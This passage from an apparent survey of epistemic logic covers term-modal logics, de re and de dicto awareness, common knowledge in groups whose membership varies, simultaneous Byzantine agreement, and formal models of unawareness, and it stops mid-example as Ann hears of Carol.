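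The price of quantifiers is decidability, though some restrictions restore it:

| Language | Is validity decidable? |
|---|---|
| propositional term-modal logic | no |
| the same, with at most one free variable inside each knowledge operator | yes |
| full term-modal logic combined with the assignment operators of program logic, as in Kooi | no, and no proof system yields all the valid formulas |
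| term-modal logic with finitely many agents, as in Occhipinti Liberman and colleagues | yes |
| Wang and Seligman's logic on S5 models | conjectured in 2018 |

A finite number of agents helps because "every agent knows p" then amounts to a finite conjunction. Wang and Seligman's logic has no quantifiers, and without names its formulas would translate into a decidable part of first-order logic. But a non-rigid name becomes a function from worlds to agents, and adding functions to that part generally makes it undecidable. Wang and Seligman remark that their logic is close to the boundary of decidability, "if not on the wrong side".

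### Two cars outside a museum

Naumov and Pavlova's logic has no quantifiers or names, but it allows agents to be absent from some worlds and can distinguish two ways of being aware of someone. A *presence relation* specifies which agents are present at which worlds, and each agent's equivalence relation is defined only on the worlds where that agent is present.

A formula in this logic describes an agent at a world. "Is hungry", for example, can be true of Ann and false of Bob at the same world. This idea goes back to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who called such logics "egocentric". Formulas have truth values only for agents who are present, so the question of what a dead agent knows does not arise. Naumov and Pavlova use three operators:

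- Kφ is true of a at w if φ is true of a at every world a cannot tell apart from w. In words, a knows φ about herself.
- Rφ is true of a at w if some agent b is present at w, φ is true of b at w, and b is present at every world a cannot tell apart from w. This is de re awareness.
- Dφ is true of a at w if, at every world a cannot tell apart from w, φ is true of some agent present there. This is de dicto awareness.

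In their example, Ann leaves a museum in Singapore after ordering a self-driving car from the company WeRide. She sees a car parked in front of the entrance and does not realise that it is an unmarked police car. A text message tells her that her WeRide has arrived, but it is around the corner, out of sight. The cars count as agents. The model has two worlds, which Ann cannot tell apart:

| World | Car in front of the entrance (c) | Car around the corner (b) |
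|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | police car | WeRide |
| w₂ | WeRide | absent |

At w₁, Ann is de re aware of a police car, because the car c is a police car there and is present at both worlds. She is not de dicto aware of a police car, because there is none at w₂.

By contrast, she is de dicto aware of a WeRide, because there is one at each world, though not the same one. She is not de re aware of a WeRide, because b is missing from w₂ and c is not a WeRide at w₁.

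De re awareness in this sense is weaker than de re knowing who. R requires only that the agent in question have the property at the actual world, while Epstein and colleagues require it at every world Ann cannot rule out. By their standard, she has no de re knowledge of a police car or of a WeRide, because c is a police car at one world and a WeRide at the other.

K obeys the usual axioms of S5. The main axioms for awareness are:

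- φ → Rφ and Kφ → Dφ. Agents are aware of themselves.
- ¬R⊥ and ¬D⊥. Nobody is aware of someone with a contradictory property.
- R(φ ∨ ψ) → Rφ ∨ Rψ. A particular agent who is "φ or ψ" is one or the other. The same principle fails for D. At a museum where Ann could not tell whether the only car was a taxi or a police car, she would be de dicto aware of something that was a taxi or a police car, but not of a taxi and not of a police car.
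- Dφ → KDφ. De dicto awareness is introspective.
- D(Rφ ∨ Dφ) → Dφ. If Ann knows that someone is aware of a spy, in either sense, then she knows that there is a spy.

Agents are always aware of themselves, so D⊤ is true even of someone who knows they are alone. Expressing that Ann is aware of somebody *else* requires a property that she lacks.

Naumov and Pavlova prove that their system is complete. The usual proof takes maximal consistent sets of formulas as worlds, but here such a set describes one agent at one world. They therefore build the model as a table with a row for each world and a column for each agent, adding rows and columns as the formulas require. An agent could lose de re awareness of someone who is missing from a new world, so the construction records who is aware of whom and includes the agents needed to preserve that awareness.

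Adding new agents to a model can also cause problems. If Ann is not de dicto aware of a spy, the model must contain a world without one. Any agent added to that world later must not be a spy, be aware of a spy, be aware of someone who is aware of a spy, and so on.

### Aware without knowing it

Whether Dφ is true of Ann depends only on the worlds she cannot tell apart. These are the same at each of those worlds, so if Dφ is true at one of them it is true at all of them, and likewise if it is false. Ann therefore knows whether she is de dicto aware of a police car. The axioms yield the negative half as follows:

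1. ¬Dφ → ¬KDφ, because what Ann knows is true.
2. ¬KDφ → K¬KDφ, by negative introspection.
3. K(¬KDφ → ¬Dφ), from the axiom Dφ → KDφ by contraposition and necessitation.
4. ¬Dφ → K¬Dφ, from steps 1 to 3 by distribution.

So an agent who lacks de dicto awareness knows that she lacks it.

By contrast, an agent may not know whether she is de re aware of something. At w₁ Ann is de re aware of a police car, but at w₂ she is not, because w₂ has no police cars. She cannot tell these worlds apart, so at w₁ she does not know that she is de re aware of a police car, and at w₂ she does not know that she is unaware of one.

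This failure comes from the property, not from presence. The claim that c is present at all the worlds Ann cannot tell apart has the same truth value at each of those worlds. If the language had a rigid name for b, the car around the corner, then "Ann is not aware of b" would be true at both worlds, and Ann would know of that very car that she was not aware of it.

### Is awareness knowledge that someone exists?

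Unlike most of the literature, Naumov and Pavlova treat awareness as a kind of knowledge, citing a dictionary that defines it as "knowledge that something exists". This suits the rules they have in mind, such as one requiring a self-driving car to give way if it is aware of an approaching vehicle. Such a rule depends on what the car's information implies about the traffic, which is what knowledge represents in epistemic logic.

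The definition fits D well, since Ann is de dicto aware of a WeRide if and only if she knows that there is one. It fits R less directly, because Ann is de re aware of a police car without knowing that any police car exists. She knows that a particular car exists, and that car happens to belong to the police.

R can also be too easy to satisfy. Suppose the modeller adds the museum's director to both worlds, working in an office upstairs. Ann would then be de re aware of the director, although she has never seen or heard of them. To avoid this, the modeller must add worlds in which someone else has the job and the actual director is absent. The formal definition therefore captures awareness of a particular agent only if the modeller has included every world that Ann's information leaves open.

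A larger difficulty is that the logic does not distinguish between Ann being unsure whether Bob is next door and Ann never having heard of him. In both cases, Bob is present in some of the worlds she cannot rule out and absent from others. Since knowledge is always true, the logic also cannot represent Ann being wrongly sure that he is absent.

The result that people know when they lack de dicto awareness is right for someone who wonders whether a WeRide is nearby and knows she has not found out, but wrong for a visitor who has never heard of self-driving cars. If the visitor's information leaves open whether there is one outside, the formula K¬D("is a self-driving car") is true of her. She then counts as knowing that she lacks this awareness, even though she lacks the concepts to think so. Naumov and Pavlova leave this conceptual kind of awareness to other work.

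## What happens to common knowledge when the group's membership is uncertain?

A name for a group can refer to different agents in different worlds, just as a name for an individual can. An agent may not know who "the doctors" or "the processes still running" are, or even whether she is one of them.

The usual definition of common knowledge assumes that the group's membership is fixed. If G consists of a and b, E_G φ is short for K_a φ ∧ K_b φ. Suppose that a and b are the only processes still running, but a cannot rule out that c is running too. Whether a knows that everyone still running knows φ should then depend partly on what c knows in the worlds a considers possible. E_G E_G φ leaves out c because G contains only a and b at every world. To include c, we have to determine the group's members separately at each world, as we do with the referent of a non-rigid name.

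Moses and Tuttle (1988), in *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge*, faced uncertain group membership when they asked what is common knowledge among the processes that never fail in a network. The set of these processes is fixed within a run of the network but differs from run to run. They therefore defined a group as a function that assigns a set of agents to each world.

### Everyone with a name, and someone with a name

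In 1993 Grove and Halpern replaced K_a with two operators for each name n. A name can belong to one agent, to several or to none, and its bearers can differ from world to world. Bílková, Christoff and Roy (2021), in *Revisiting Epistemic Logic with Names*, restate the truth clauses as follows:

- E_n φ, "everyone named n knows φ", is true at w if, for every agent a who has the name n at w, φ is true at all the worlds accessible to a from w;
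- S_n φ, "someone named n knows φ", is true at w if this holds for at least one agent who has the name n at w.

Their example has two agents, here called Ann and Bob, and two names, "Trump supporter" (n) and "troll" (m). Let p be "Trump was impeached" and q "Trump lost the election".

| World | p | q | Supporters | Trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | true | true | Ann, Bob | nobody |
| v | true | false | Ann | Bob |
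| u | false | true | Bob | Bob |
| s | false | false | nobody | Ann, Bob |

Ann knows whether p is true but not whether q is, so she cannot tell w from v, or u from s. Bob knows whether q is true but not whether p is, so he cannot tell w from u, or v from s.

There are no trolls at w, so E_m φ is true there for every φ. In particular, every troll knows p and every troll knows ¬p. S_m φ is false there for every φ, so no troll knows even p ∨ ¬p. E_m ⊥ is true exactly where there are no trolls, just as K_b ⊥ in KB4 is true exactly where b is dead.

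Axiom T fails for E_m at w, because p is true there but every troll at w "knows" ¬p. It holds for S_m, because S_m φ requires an actual agent who knows φ. But S does not combine what different members know. At w one supporter, Ann, knows p and another, Bob, knows q, but no supporter knows p ∧ q. Bílková and colleagues add an operator for what the members of some non-empty part of the group would know if they pooled their information. In this sense, the supporters at w know p ∧ q.

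### Why introspection fails

Ann and Bob each satisfy all of S5, but both introspection axioms fail for both operators:

- E_n p → E_n E_n p fails at v. Ann is the only supporter there, and she knows p. But she considers w possible, where Bob is a supporter too and does not know p.
- ¬E_n p → E_n ¬E_n p fails at w. Bob is a supporter who does not know p. But Ann considers v possible, where she is the only supporter, so that every supporter knows p.
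- S_m q → S_m S_m q fails at u. Bob is the only troll there, and he knows q. But he considers w possible, where there are no trolls, so he does not know that any troll knows q.
- ¬S_m ¬p → S_m ¬S_m ¬p fails at v. No troll there knows ¬p, because p is true. But Bob, the only troll, considers s possible, where Ann is a troll and knows ¬p.

At u, Bob is a troll but doesn't know it. If agents always know which names they have, positive introspection holds for S, because someone named n who knows φ also knows that someone named n knows φ. It can still fail for E, as it does in the first counterexample, where the supporters always know that they are supporters.

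Grove and Halpern's axioms are correspondingly weak. Besides propositional logic and modus ponens, they consist of distribution and necessitation for E_n and three further principles:

- S_n φ → φ;
- (S_n φ ∧ E_n(φ → ψ)) → S_n ψ;
- ¬E_n ⊥ → S_n ⊤, which means that if n has any bearers, at least one of them knows what is trivially true.

Grove and Halpern proved these axioms complete for models with equivalence relations, and Bílková and colleagues proved them complete for models whose relations need only be reflexive. Requiring individual agents to introspect therefore adds no laws about what everyone with a given name knows, or about what someone with that name knows, so critics of axioms 4 and 5 can accept the same system.

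### Common knowledge in a changing group

Common knowledge among the bearers of n, written C_n φ, again means that E_n φ, E_n E_n φ and so on are all true. That is, φ is true at every world reachable in one or more steps, where each step follows an arrow of someone who has the name n *at the world where the step begins*.

At w, p ∨ q is common knowledge among the supporters. The supporters' arrows lead from w to v and u, but not on to s, because Bob is not a supporter at v and Ann is not one at u. If we took Ann and Bob as a fixed group, p ∨ q would not be common knowledge, since their arrows lead to s, where p and q are both false.

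Conversely, a fact can be common knowledge in a fixed group but not among the trolls. At v, Bob is the only troll and he knows ¬q, so ¬q is common knowledge in the fixed group that contains only Bob. But ¬q is not common knowledge among the trolls, because Bob considers s possible, where Ann is also a troll, and at s Ann considers u possible, where q is true.

The axiomatisation hardly changes. Bílková and colleagues add distribution and necessitation for C_n, as well as the fixed-group axiom and induction rule with n in place of G, and prove the resulting system complete. Unlike common knowledge in a fixed group of S5 agents, C_n φ does not imply φ, because everything is common knowledge in an empty group.

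### "If I am a member, then φ"

Moses and Tuttle chose a different definition. For everyone in a group to know φ, they do not require K_i φ of each member i, but only

K_i(i is in the group → φ).

The new condition makes no difference for a fixed group, because every agent knows who belongs to the group. If membership varies, the condition is weaker, because agents can disregard the worlds where they are not members.

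Van der Meyden (2025), in *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*, compares the two definitions and calls the second one common *belief*. Under this definition, an agent outside the group can believe something false. At w, p is true and Bob is not a troll. The only world he considers possible where he is a troll is u, and p is false there. He therefore knows at w that if he is a troll, p is false, which means he "believes" ¬p. A member cannot be wrong in this way, because the actual world is among the worlds that determine what a member believes.

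For common belief, a step counts only if the agent belongs to the group at *both* ends of the arrow. This leaves fewer worlds to check, so whatever is common knowledge in a group is also common belief in it. The converse fails in the troll example. At v, ¬q is common belief among the trolls but not common knowledge. The step from s to u no longer counts, because Ann is not a troll at u, and ¬q is true at v and s.

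The second definition also satisfies all of S5, the more familiar logic, as Moses and Tuttle show. Its steps can be taken in either direction. (They also require φ to be true, which matters only if the group is empty.) The first definition does not satisfy negative introspection. At v, ¬q is not common knowledge among the trolls, but three steps lead from v to w, where there are no trolls and so everything is common knowledge among them. At v, it is therefore not common knowledge among the trolls that ¬q is not common knowledge among them.

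The two definitions agree if members always know that they are members, because every step that begins inside the group also ends inside it.

### Acting at the same moment

Moses and Tuttle preferred the conditional definition because of its connection with simultaneous action. Their processes work in rounds, and in each round every process sends messages and then receives those sent to it. A faulty process keeps running but fails to send some of its messages, and it may not detect the failure. So a nonfaulty process may be unable to determine that it is nonfaulty.

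Suppose that whenever one nonfaulty process performs a certain action, all nonfaulty processes perform it in the same round. Let ψ be "a nonfaulty process is performing the action".

1. If ψ is true, every nonfaulty process is performing the action.
2. Each of them knows that it is performing the action. It therefore knows that *if it is nonfaulty*, ψ is true.
3. So ψ implies that every nonfaulty process knows ψ in the conditional sense.
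4. By the induction rule, ψ implies that ψ is common knowledge among the nonfaulty processes, in the same sense.

Step 3 would not follow if "knows ψ" meant K_i ψ, because a process that cannot rule out being faulty also cannot rule out that it is acting alone.

Simultaneous action therefore requires common knowledge in the conditional sense, and Moses and Tuttle show that such knowledge is also enough. In one of their examples, an outside source sends a "start" signal to some of the processes at unpredictable times, and all nonfaulty processes then have to "fire" in the same round. In the solution, each process sends everything it knows to all the others in every round until it is common knowledge that some process has received the signal, and then fires. No other procedure fires earlier given the same signals and failures.

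Working out whether something is common knowledge is NP-hard if faulty processes can fail both to send and to receive messages, so no procedure that always acts as early as possible can run efficiently unless P = NP. The problem is hard because a missing message may be the fault of either the sender or the receiver. If the receiver can tell which of them is at fault, the problem becomes tractable again.

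### How many rounds does agreement take?

The best-known result of this kind concerns *simultaneous Byzantine agreement*. Each process starts with the value 0 or 1, and at most t of them can crash. A process that crashes sends only some of its messages in the round in which it crashes and none afterwards. The processes that do not crash must all decide on the same value in the same round, and if every process started with the same value, they must choose it.

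Computer scientists already knew that this takes t + 1 rounds in the worst case, and every known procedure took that long in every run. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (Dwork and Moses, 1986) determined exactly how many rounds each pattern of crashes requires. *Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Moses, 1986) sets out the reasoning.

Suppose every process sends everything it knows to all the others in each round. A round is *clean* if no process crashes in it. After a clean round, all the surviving processes have the same information about the starting values, and this remains true in later rounds. They can decide as soon as it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred. At most t processes crash, so at least one of the first t + 1 rounds is clean, and the survivors can always decide after round t + 1.

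Early crashes allow an earlier decision. Suppose k + j processes have crashed by the end of round k. At most t − k − j can still crash, but there are t + 1 − k − j rounds from round k + 1 to round t + 1 − j, so at least one of these rounds is clean. Moses describes the j extra crashes as "wasted" because they don't delay a clean round. If j is the largest excess the survivors could detect at any point by pooling their information, they can decide after round t + 1 − j, and no procedure can decide sooner.

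For example, suppose t is 3 and there are at least five processes. If three processes crash in the first round and a survivor notices all three crashes in that round, two of the crashes are wasted and the survivors can decide after round 2. If no process crashes, no crashes are wasted and the decision takes four rounds. In that case, every process has all the starting values after the first round, but none can be sure that the others do, because a sender might have crashed before reaching everyone.

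The requirement about starting values causes these delays. Dwork and Moses also consider a weaker task, in which the processes only have to agree on a value and each value must be the outcome of at least one run. Two rounds are always enough for this task.

### What the "fail" state does

Dwork and Moses could use the first definition of common knowledge, which omits the condition "if I am a member", because they put every crashed process in the special "fail" state. Their group consists of the *active* processes, those that have not crashed so far. An active process is not in the "fail" state, so it knows that it is active, and the two definitions agree.

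Fagin and colleagues model a crash differently. Their crashed process only loses the ability to get messages out, and it may not know this. An active process may then be unsure whether it is still active, so they use the conditional definition. In KB4, living agents know that they are alive, so this problem does not arise. KB4 also needs no new operator for "every living member of G knows φ". K_a φ is automatically true wherever a is dead, so E_G φ already has this meaning.

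An active process may still be faulty, because it may crash later. Some papers require only the processes that never crash to agree, while others require all the active ones to agree. Van der Meyden shows that the two requirements are equivalent as long as at least one process never fails. If two processes are active now, there is a possible run that has been the same up to this point but in which neither ever fails. They have to act together in that run. Their actions depend only on their local states, which are the same in both runs, so they act together in the actual run as well.

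Even if every active process knows that it is active, it may not know which others are, and this affects what the active processes know when they pool their information. In an example from Moses, one process sends its starting value to a second process and crashes before telling anyone else. The second process crashes in the same round, after sending all its own messages. The survivors do not have the first process's value, even collectively. But they cannot rule out that the second process is still active, in which case the active processes together would have the value. So the survivors do not know, even jointly, that the active processes lack it.

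The conditional definition works well if only the nonfaulty processes have to agree. A process that is unsure whether it is faulty can act as if it were not, because its action does not matter if it is wrong. Neiger and Tuttle (1990) consider tasks in which a faulty process that acts at all has to act consistently with the others. They find solutions for several kinds of failure, but for one kind the processes cannot coordinate even in runs where nothing goes wrong.

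### Groups defined by a property

The claim "Doctors agree that smoking is bad for your health" does not depend on exactly who the doctors are. *Common Knowledge of Abstract Groups* therefore defines groups by a description, such as "parents of teenagers", written in a separate language for agents. The formula C_ψ φ means that φ is common knowledge among the agents who fit the description ψ.

This makes it unnecessary to list the members, but it does not allow uncertainty about them, because the same agents fit a description at every world. With this restriction, the logic has a complete set of axioms, and deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is EXPTIME-complete for a wide range of description languages, as it is for common knowledge in groups listed by name. Bílková and colleagues let membership vary, but they give no such bound for their logic.

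Describing a group can take much less space than listing its members. In a version of the muddy children puzzle with n rows of k hidden marks, each agent sees all but one mark in each row. There are kⁿ possible combinations of unseen marks, so a list of agents could be exponentially long, while a description such as "those who cannot see the second mark in the first row" stays short.

### Infinitely many agents

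Sometimes the number of agents is not known in advance, as with programs on the internet. Halpern and Shore (1999), in *Reasoning About Common Knowledge with Infinitely Many Agents*, suggest treating the set of agents as infinite in such cases. The truth clauses for E_G and C_G stay the same, but E_G φ no longer abbreviates a conjunction, because the conjunction would be infinite and formulas are finite.

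The axioms can still require that if everyone in G knows φ, then each member knows φ. They can only approximate the converse, by requiring that if finitely many agents and groups together include all of G, and all of them know φ, then everyone in G knows φ. If the only group in the language is the infinite set of all agents, this second axiom has no useful instances. Halpern and Shore describe a non-standard interpretation in which all the basic axioms hold and each agent knows p, but "everyone knows p" is false.

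Even so, they prove that the axioms are complete, with a few additions for logics such as S5 and KD45. The missing inference would need infinitely many premises. A single formula can name only finitely many agents, so it cannot by itself rule out that some unnamed agent is ignorant of p.

Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable takes essentially exponential time, however large the groups are, provided that we can answer certain questions about who belongs to them. For example, "everyone in G knows p, but not everyone in H does" is satisfiable only if H has a member who is not in G, so we must be able to tell whether it does. If agents have positive introspection, we must also be able to tell whether removing some groups from another leaves exactly one agent, and if they have negative introspection, whether it leaves exactly m agents, for certain numbers m. These questions also arise for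 finite groups. A security system that can list everyone a name stands for may still need a way to find out who falls under one name but not another.

An infinite list lets the modeller include agents whom nobody has counted, but every agent on it is still present at every world, and every group has the same members in all of them.

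## What if an agent has no conception of another agent?

Some agents in a model may never have heard of others. Suppose that Carol is in the next room and Ann has no idea that Carol exists. Ann cannot think about Carol at all, so she is neither unsure whether Carol is there nor sure that she is not. Van Ditmarsch (2013), in *Awareness and knowledge*, distinguishes logics of knowledge, which model uncertainty, from logics of awareness, which model incompleteness, such as a gap in the agent's vocabulary.

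The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1994 that an agent is aware of φ if she knows φ or knows that she does not know it. She is then unaware of φ if

¬K_a φ ∧ ¬K_a ¬K_a φ.

This definition fits Ann if φ is "Carol is present". She does not know φ, and she does not know that she does not know it. But by axiom 5 (negative introspection), ¬K_a φ implies K_a ¬K_a φ, so these two conditions can never both hold. Schipper (2014) points out in *Awareness* that negative introspection therefore makes every agent aware of everything under this definition. KB4 and K45 also contain axiom 5, so although they let Carol be absent from some worlds, they don't let Ann be unaware of her.

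### Why dropping axiom 5 is not enough

Axiom 5 has many critics, and weaker logics such as S4 do without it. In S4 the formula above can be true, but it can be true even of someone who is aware of the proposition. A woman looking at the only real barn in a valley of fakes does not know that it is a barn, and does not know that she does not know it, yet she is aware of the question. Modica and Rustichini's formula is therefore at best a necessary condition for unawareness.

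In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini asked whether any other notion of unawareness would fit into a possible-worlds model. They left "a is unaware of φ", written U_a φ, undefined and required only three things of it:

- *Plausibility*: U_a φ → (¬K_a φ ∧ ¬K_a ¬K_a φ). Someone who is unaware of φ does not know φ and does not know that she does not know it.
- *AU reflection*: U_a φ → U_a U_a φ. Someone who is unaware of φ is also unaware of being unaware of it.
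- *KU introspection*: ¬K_a U_a φ. Nobody knows of a particular φ that she is unaware of it.

They proved that if these conditions hold at every world, and necessitation holds too, then nobody is unaware of anything. Let φ be "Carol is present", and suppose that U_a φ is true at some world:

1. U_a U_a φ, by AU reflection.
2. ¬K_a ¬K_a U_a φ, from step 1 by plausibility, with U_a φ in place of φ.
3. ¬K_a U_a φ is true at every world, by KU introspection.
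4. K_a ¬K_a U_a φ, from step 3 by necessitation.

Steps 2 and 4 contradict each other.

The proof does not use axioms T, 4 or 5, or even distribution, so changing the conditions on the arrows does not help. In KB4 and K45, one has to restrict KU introspection to agents who are present, because absent agents "know" everything. The proof still works because agents who are present know that they are present.

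The barn example avoids the theorem only by violating AU reflection. No agent a can know U_a φ, where U_a φ abbreviates Modica and Rustichini's formula. She would have to know that she does not know φ, but by axiom T it would also be true that she does not know this, which is a contradiction. So ¬K_a U_a φ is valid, and the woman knows it by necessitation. She is therefore aware of U_a φ, the unawareness that the definition attributes to her.

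Necessitation is the natural rule to give up, since it makes every agent know the valid formulas about Carol. Schipper also mentions a less visible assumption in these models. If two formulas are true at exactly the same worlds, an agent who knows one knows the other, and an agent unaware of one is unaware of the other. "Carol either knows that it is raining or does not" is true at the same worlds as "it is raining or it is not", so Ann cannot be aware of only one of them in such a model.

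### Awareness sets

Fagin and Halpern had already removed both assumptions in 1988, in a logic they designed for agents who are not logically omniscient. They give each agent an *awareness set* at each world, which is a set of formulas. K_a φ keeps its truth clause but now stands only for implicit knowledge. The language has two new operators:

- A_a φ, "a is aware of φ", is true at w if φ belongs to a's awareness set at w;
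- X_a φ, "a explicitly knows φ", is true at w if both K_a φ and A_a φ are.

An awareness set may contain any formulas. It could contain φ ∧ ψ but not ψ ∧ φ, which Schipper suggests might describe people who stop reading a list of search results halfway down. To model unawareness as the lack of a concept, most authors add two restrictions. An agent is aware of a formula if and only if she is aware of every basic fact in it, and her awareness set is the same at all the worlds she cannot tell apart.

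If the relations are equivalence relations, explicit knowledge then obeys axiom 5 and necessitation only within the limits of awareness:

- (¬X_a φ ∧ A_a φ) → X_a ¬X_a φ;
- if φ is a theorem, so is A_a φ → X_a φ.

If we replace K with X, step 4 of the proof no longer follows, because Ann is not aware of the formula in question. Modica and Rustichini's definition of awareness also works again. Halpern proved in 2001 that A_a φ is equivalent to X_a φ ∨ X_a ¬X_a φ in these models.

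None of this makes Ann unaware of Carol. The only basic fact in "Carol knows that the coin lies heads up" is the one about the coin, so if Ann is aware of that fact, the first restriction makes her aware of the whole sentence. But Fagin and Halpern's general definition also lets the modeller choose a different restriction, under which an agent is aware of a formula exactly if she is aware of every basic fact *and every agent* it mentions. If Ann is unaware of Carol, her awareness set then omits all formulas that mention Carol.

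Implicit knowledge remains an odd notion here. Ann implicitly knows that Carol is present if Carol is present at every world accessible to Ann, and Ann also implicitly knows that she is unaware of Carol's presence. Schipper compares this to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, also object to the definition of explicit knowledge. They describe a geometry student who is asked whether an angle is 30 degrees. She is aware of that statement but not of the exterior angle theorem she would need to prove it. Under the definition, she explicitly knows the answer even though she could not give it, because her implicit knowledge includes the theorem and all its consequences. In their own logic, an agent also cannot tell apart two worlds that differ only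 in facts of which she is unaware. The student cannot tell the actual world from one where an intermediate result is false, and she cannot tell that second world from one where the angle is not 30 degrees, so she does not explicitly know the answer.

### Worlds with a smaller vocabulary

In 2006, Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper took another approach, using several sets of worlds, or *spaces*, that differ in how much their worlds describe. An agent's arrows may lead from a world in one space to worlds in another space that describe less.

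Schipper illustrates this with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner has thought of a lawsuit that would lower the price by $20, but not of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. The buyer has thought of the innovation but not of the lawsuit. The model has four spaces:

| Space | Worlds |
|---|---|
| both issues | four, one for each combination |
| lawsuit only | two |
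| innovation only | two |
| neither issue | one |

The owner's arrows lead from every world in the richest space to both worlds of the lawsuit-only space. The buyer's arrows lead from there to the single world in the poorest space, so the owner knows that the buyer has never thought of the lawsuit. If all possibilities are equally likely, the owner values a share at $90 and the buyer at $110. Both are eager to trade at $100, and each thinks the other is indifferent.

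A formula has a truth value only in spaces whose vocabulary includes it, and an agent is aware of the formula if it has a truth value at the worlds she considers possible. This blocks step 4 of the impossibility proof in another way. ¬K_a U_a φ is true wherever it has a truth value, but it has none at the worlds Ann considers possible, so she does not know it. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, by Halpern and Rêgo, shows that these models remain close to the standard ones. If a formula counts as valid only when it is true at every world, adding an axiom requiring every formula to be true or false gives S5.

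These models can express exactly as much about knowledge and awareness as awareness sets with the usual two restrictions, but they have the advantage of containing each agent's own view of the situation. The owner could use the lawsuit-only space and the poorest space to reason about the buyer. Showing the buyer a model with awareness sets would draw attention to the lawsuit.

They cannot represent unawareness of agents either. Heifetz and colleagues prove that A_a φ is equivalent to A_a K_b φ for any agents a and b. A modeller can treat "Carol is present" as a basic fact and leave it out of the poorer spaces, but if Ann is aware of the coin, she will still be aware of "Carol knows that the coin lies heads up". It also follows that if everyone is aware of something, they have common awareness of it, meaning that everyone is aware that everyone is aware of it, and so on.

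Galanis (2007), in *Unawareness of Theorems*, criticizes how these models connect the spaces. Sherlock Holmes knows that no intruder entered a stable, because the dog did not bark. Watson wonders about an intruder but has not thought of the dog. The model carries Holmes's knowledge over unchanged into Watson's poorer space, so Watson concludes that Holmes knows whether there was an intruder, although Watson cannot conceive of how Holmes could have found out. Galanis drops the condition responsible for this, and Watson then concludes, wrongly but without making a logical mistake, that Holmes does not know.

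A person can also be a missing link of this kind. Suppose Ann is unaware of Carol, who is Bob's only source of information about the coin. Ann then has no reason to think that Bob knows which side is up. Her unawareness of Carol limits what she can work out about Bob, even though she knows him well.

### Knowing that one has missed something

Oliver Board and Kim-Sau Chung model agents who can be unaware of *objects*. In their models, as Schipper describes them, each world specifies which objects are real and which objects each agent is aware of. An agent is aware of a formula if she is aware of every object that its free variables stand for. Everyone is aware of a sentence without free variables, such as "everything real is made of atoms", because it mentions no particular object.

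If people count as objects, Ann can be unaware of the object Carol and hence of "x is real" when x stands for Carol. But the letters on the knowledge operators come from a separate, fixed list, and awareness of K_c φ depends only on the objects mentioned in φ. Making Ann unaware of Carol as someone who knows things would require putting variables on the operators, as Wang and Seligman do, and counting what those variables stand for among the objects a formula mentions.

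Quantifiers also make it possible to describe someone who knows that there is *something* of which she is unaware. KU introspection does not exclude this, since it concerns a particular φ. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, give the example of a family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist. The doctor knows that the oncologist is aware of treatments she has never heard of, but she could not name one. If a is the doctor and b the oncologist, this is

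X_a ∃x(A_b x ∧ ¬A_a x),

where x ranges over formulas. It differs from ∃x X_a(A_b x ∧ ¬A_a x), which would mean that there is a particular formula of which the doctor knows that she is unaware. To keep the definition of truth from going round in circles, x ranges only over formulas without quantifiers. Otherwise the truth of ∀x x would depend on every formula, including ∀x x itself. The logic has a complete set of axioms, but its validity problem is undecidable.

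With this formula, Ann can suspect from Bob's glances at the door that he has something in mind that has never occurred to her. But she cannot know that it is a person, because x stands for formulas, not agents.

In the 2006 models, Ann still could not be unsure whether there was anything she was unaware of. All worlds share one language, and her awareness set is the same at every world she considers possible, so it covers the whole language at all of those worlds or at none of them. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (2009) lets the language vary between worlds. Ann can then consider possible both a world where she is aware of the whole language and another whose language goes beyond hers.

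### Models that look the same to someone

Van Ditmarsch and French (2009), in *Awareness and Forgetting of Facts and Agents*, model agents who can become aware of facts or of other agents, and can forget about them. *Semantics for Knowledge and Change of Awareness* bases the account on *awareness bisimulation*, a way of matching worlds that ignores differences the agents cannot conceive of.

Van Ditmarsch and colleagues spell out the definition for facts. Let Q be a set of basic facts, and let s and s′ be worlds in two models. They match for Q if:

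- the same facts in Q are true at both;
- each agent is aware of the same facts in Q at both;
- whenever an agent has an arrow from s to some t, she has one from s′ to some t′ such that t and t′ match for *those facts in Q of which she is aware at s*, and the same holds with the two models exchanged.

The set of relevant facts can shrink with every arrow. Suppose Q contains p and q, and Bob is aware only of p. Then the worlds he considers possible in the two models must agree about p but may differ about q. If Ann is aware of neither fact at those worlds, the worlds she considers possible from there may differ about both. This is reasonable because Bob's picture of Ann's thoughts can include only facts that he is aware of and that he thinks she is aware of.

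Van Ditmarsch and colleagues prove that every formula that mentions only facts in Q has the same truth value in matching worlds. So if two models match for the facts Ann is aware of, she has the same explicit knowledge in both.

They use this to replace implicit knowledge with *speculative* knowledge. Ann speculatively knows φ if φ is true at every world she considers possible, and also at every world in any model that matches one of these on the facts she is aware of. So φ stays true however one fills in the things she has never thought of. Newton did not speculatively know the theory of relativity, but he speculatively knew that it was either true or not. An agent explicitly knows φ if she speculatively knows it and is aware of it. This gives the same explicit knowledge as Fagin and Halpern's definition, because if she is aware of every fact in φ, then φ has the same truth value at matching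 worlds.

One can apply the definition to agents by including them, along with facts, in Q and the awareness sets, and by requiring the third condition only for agents in Q. Two models then look the same to Ann if they differ only in Carol's arrows and in what others know about Carol.

### Ann hears of Carol

The coin lies heads up. Carol has looked at it, and Ann and Bob have not. Bob knows that Carol has looked and that Ann has never heard of Carol. We can model this with two worlds, H and T. Ann's and Bob's arrows connect each world to itself and to the other, while Carol has only a loop at each. At both worlds Bob is aware of everything, and Ann is aware of the coin, herself and Bob.

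At H, Ann explicitly knows that she does not know which side is up, and that Bob does not know either. Bob explicitly knows that Carol is present, and that Ann is unaware of it:

X_b alive(c) ∧ X_b ¬A_a alive(c).

If Ann has no conception of Carol, she does not know that Carol is present. She does not even know "Carol is present or Carol is not present", or that there are things about Carol she does not know. She also does not know that Bob is thinking of Carol, since any formula about his thoughts of Carol mentions Carol.

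Then Bob says, "Carol is next door."

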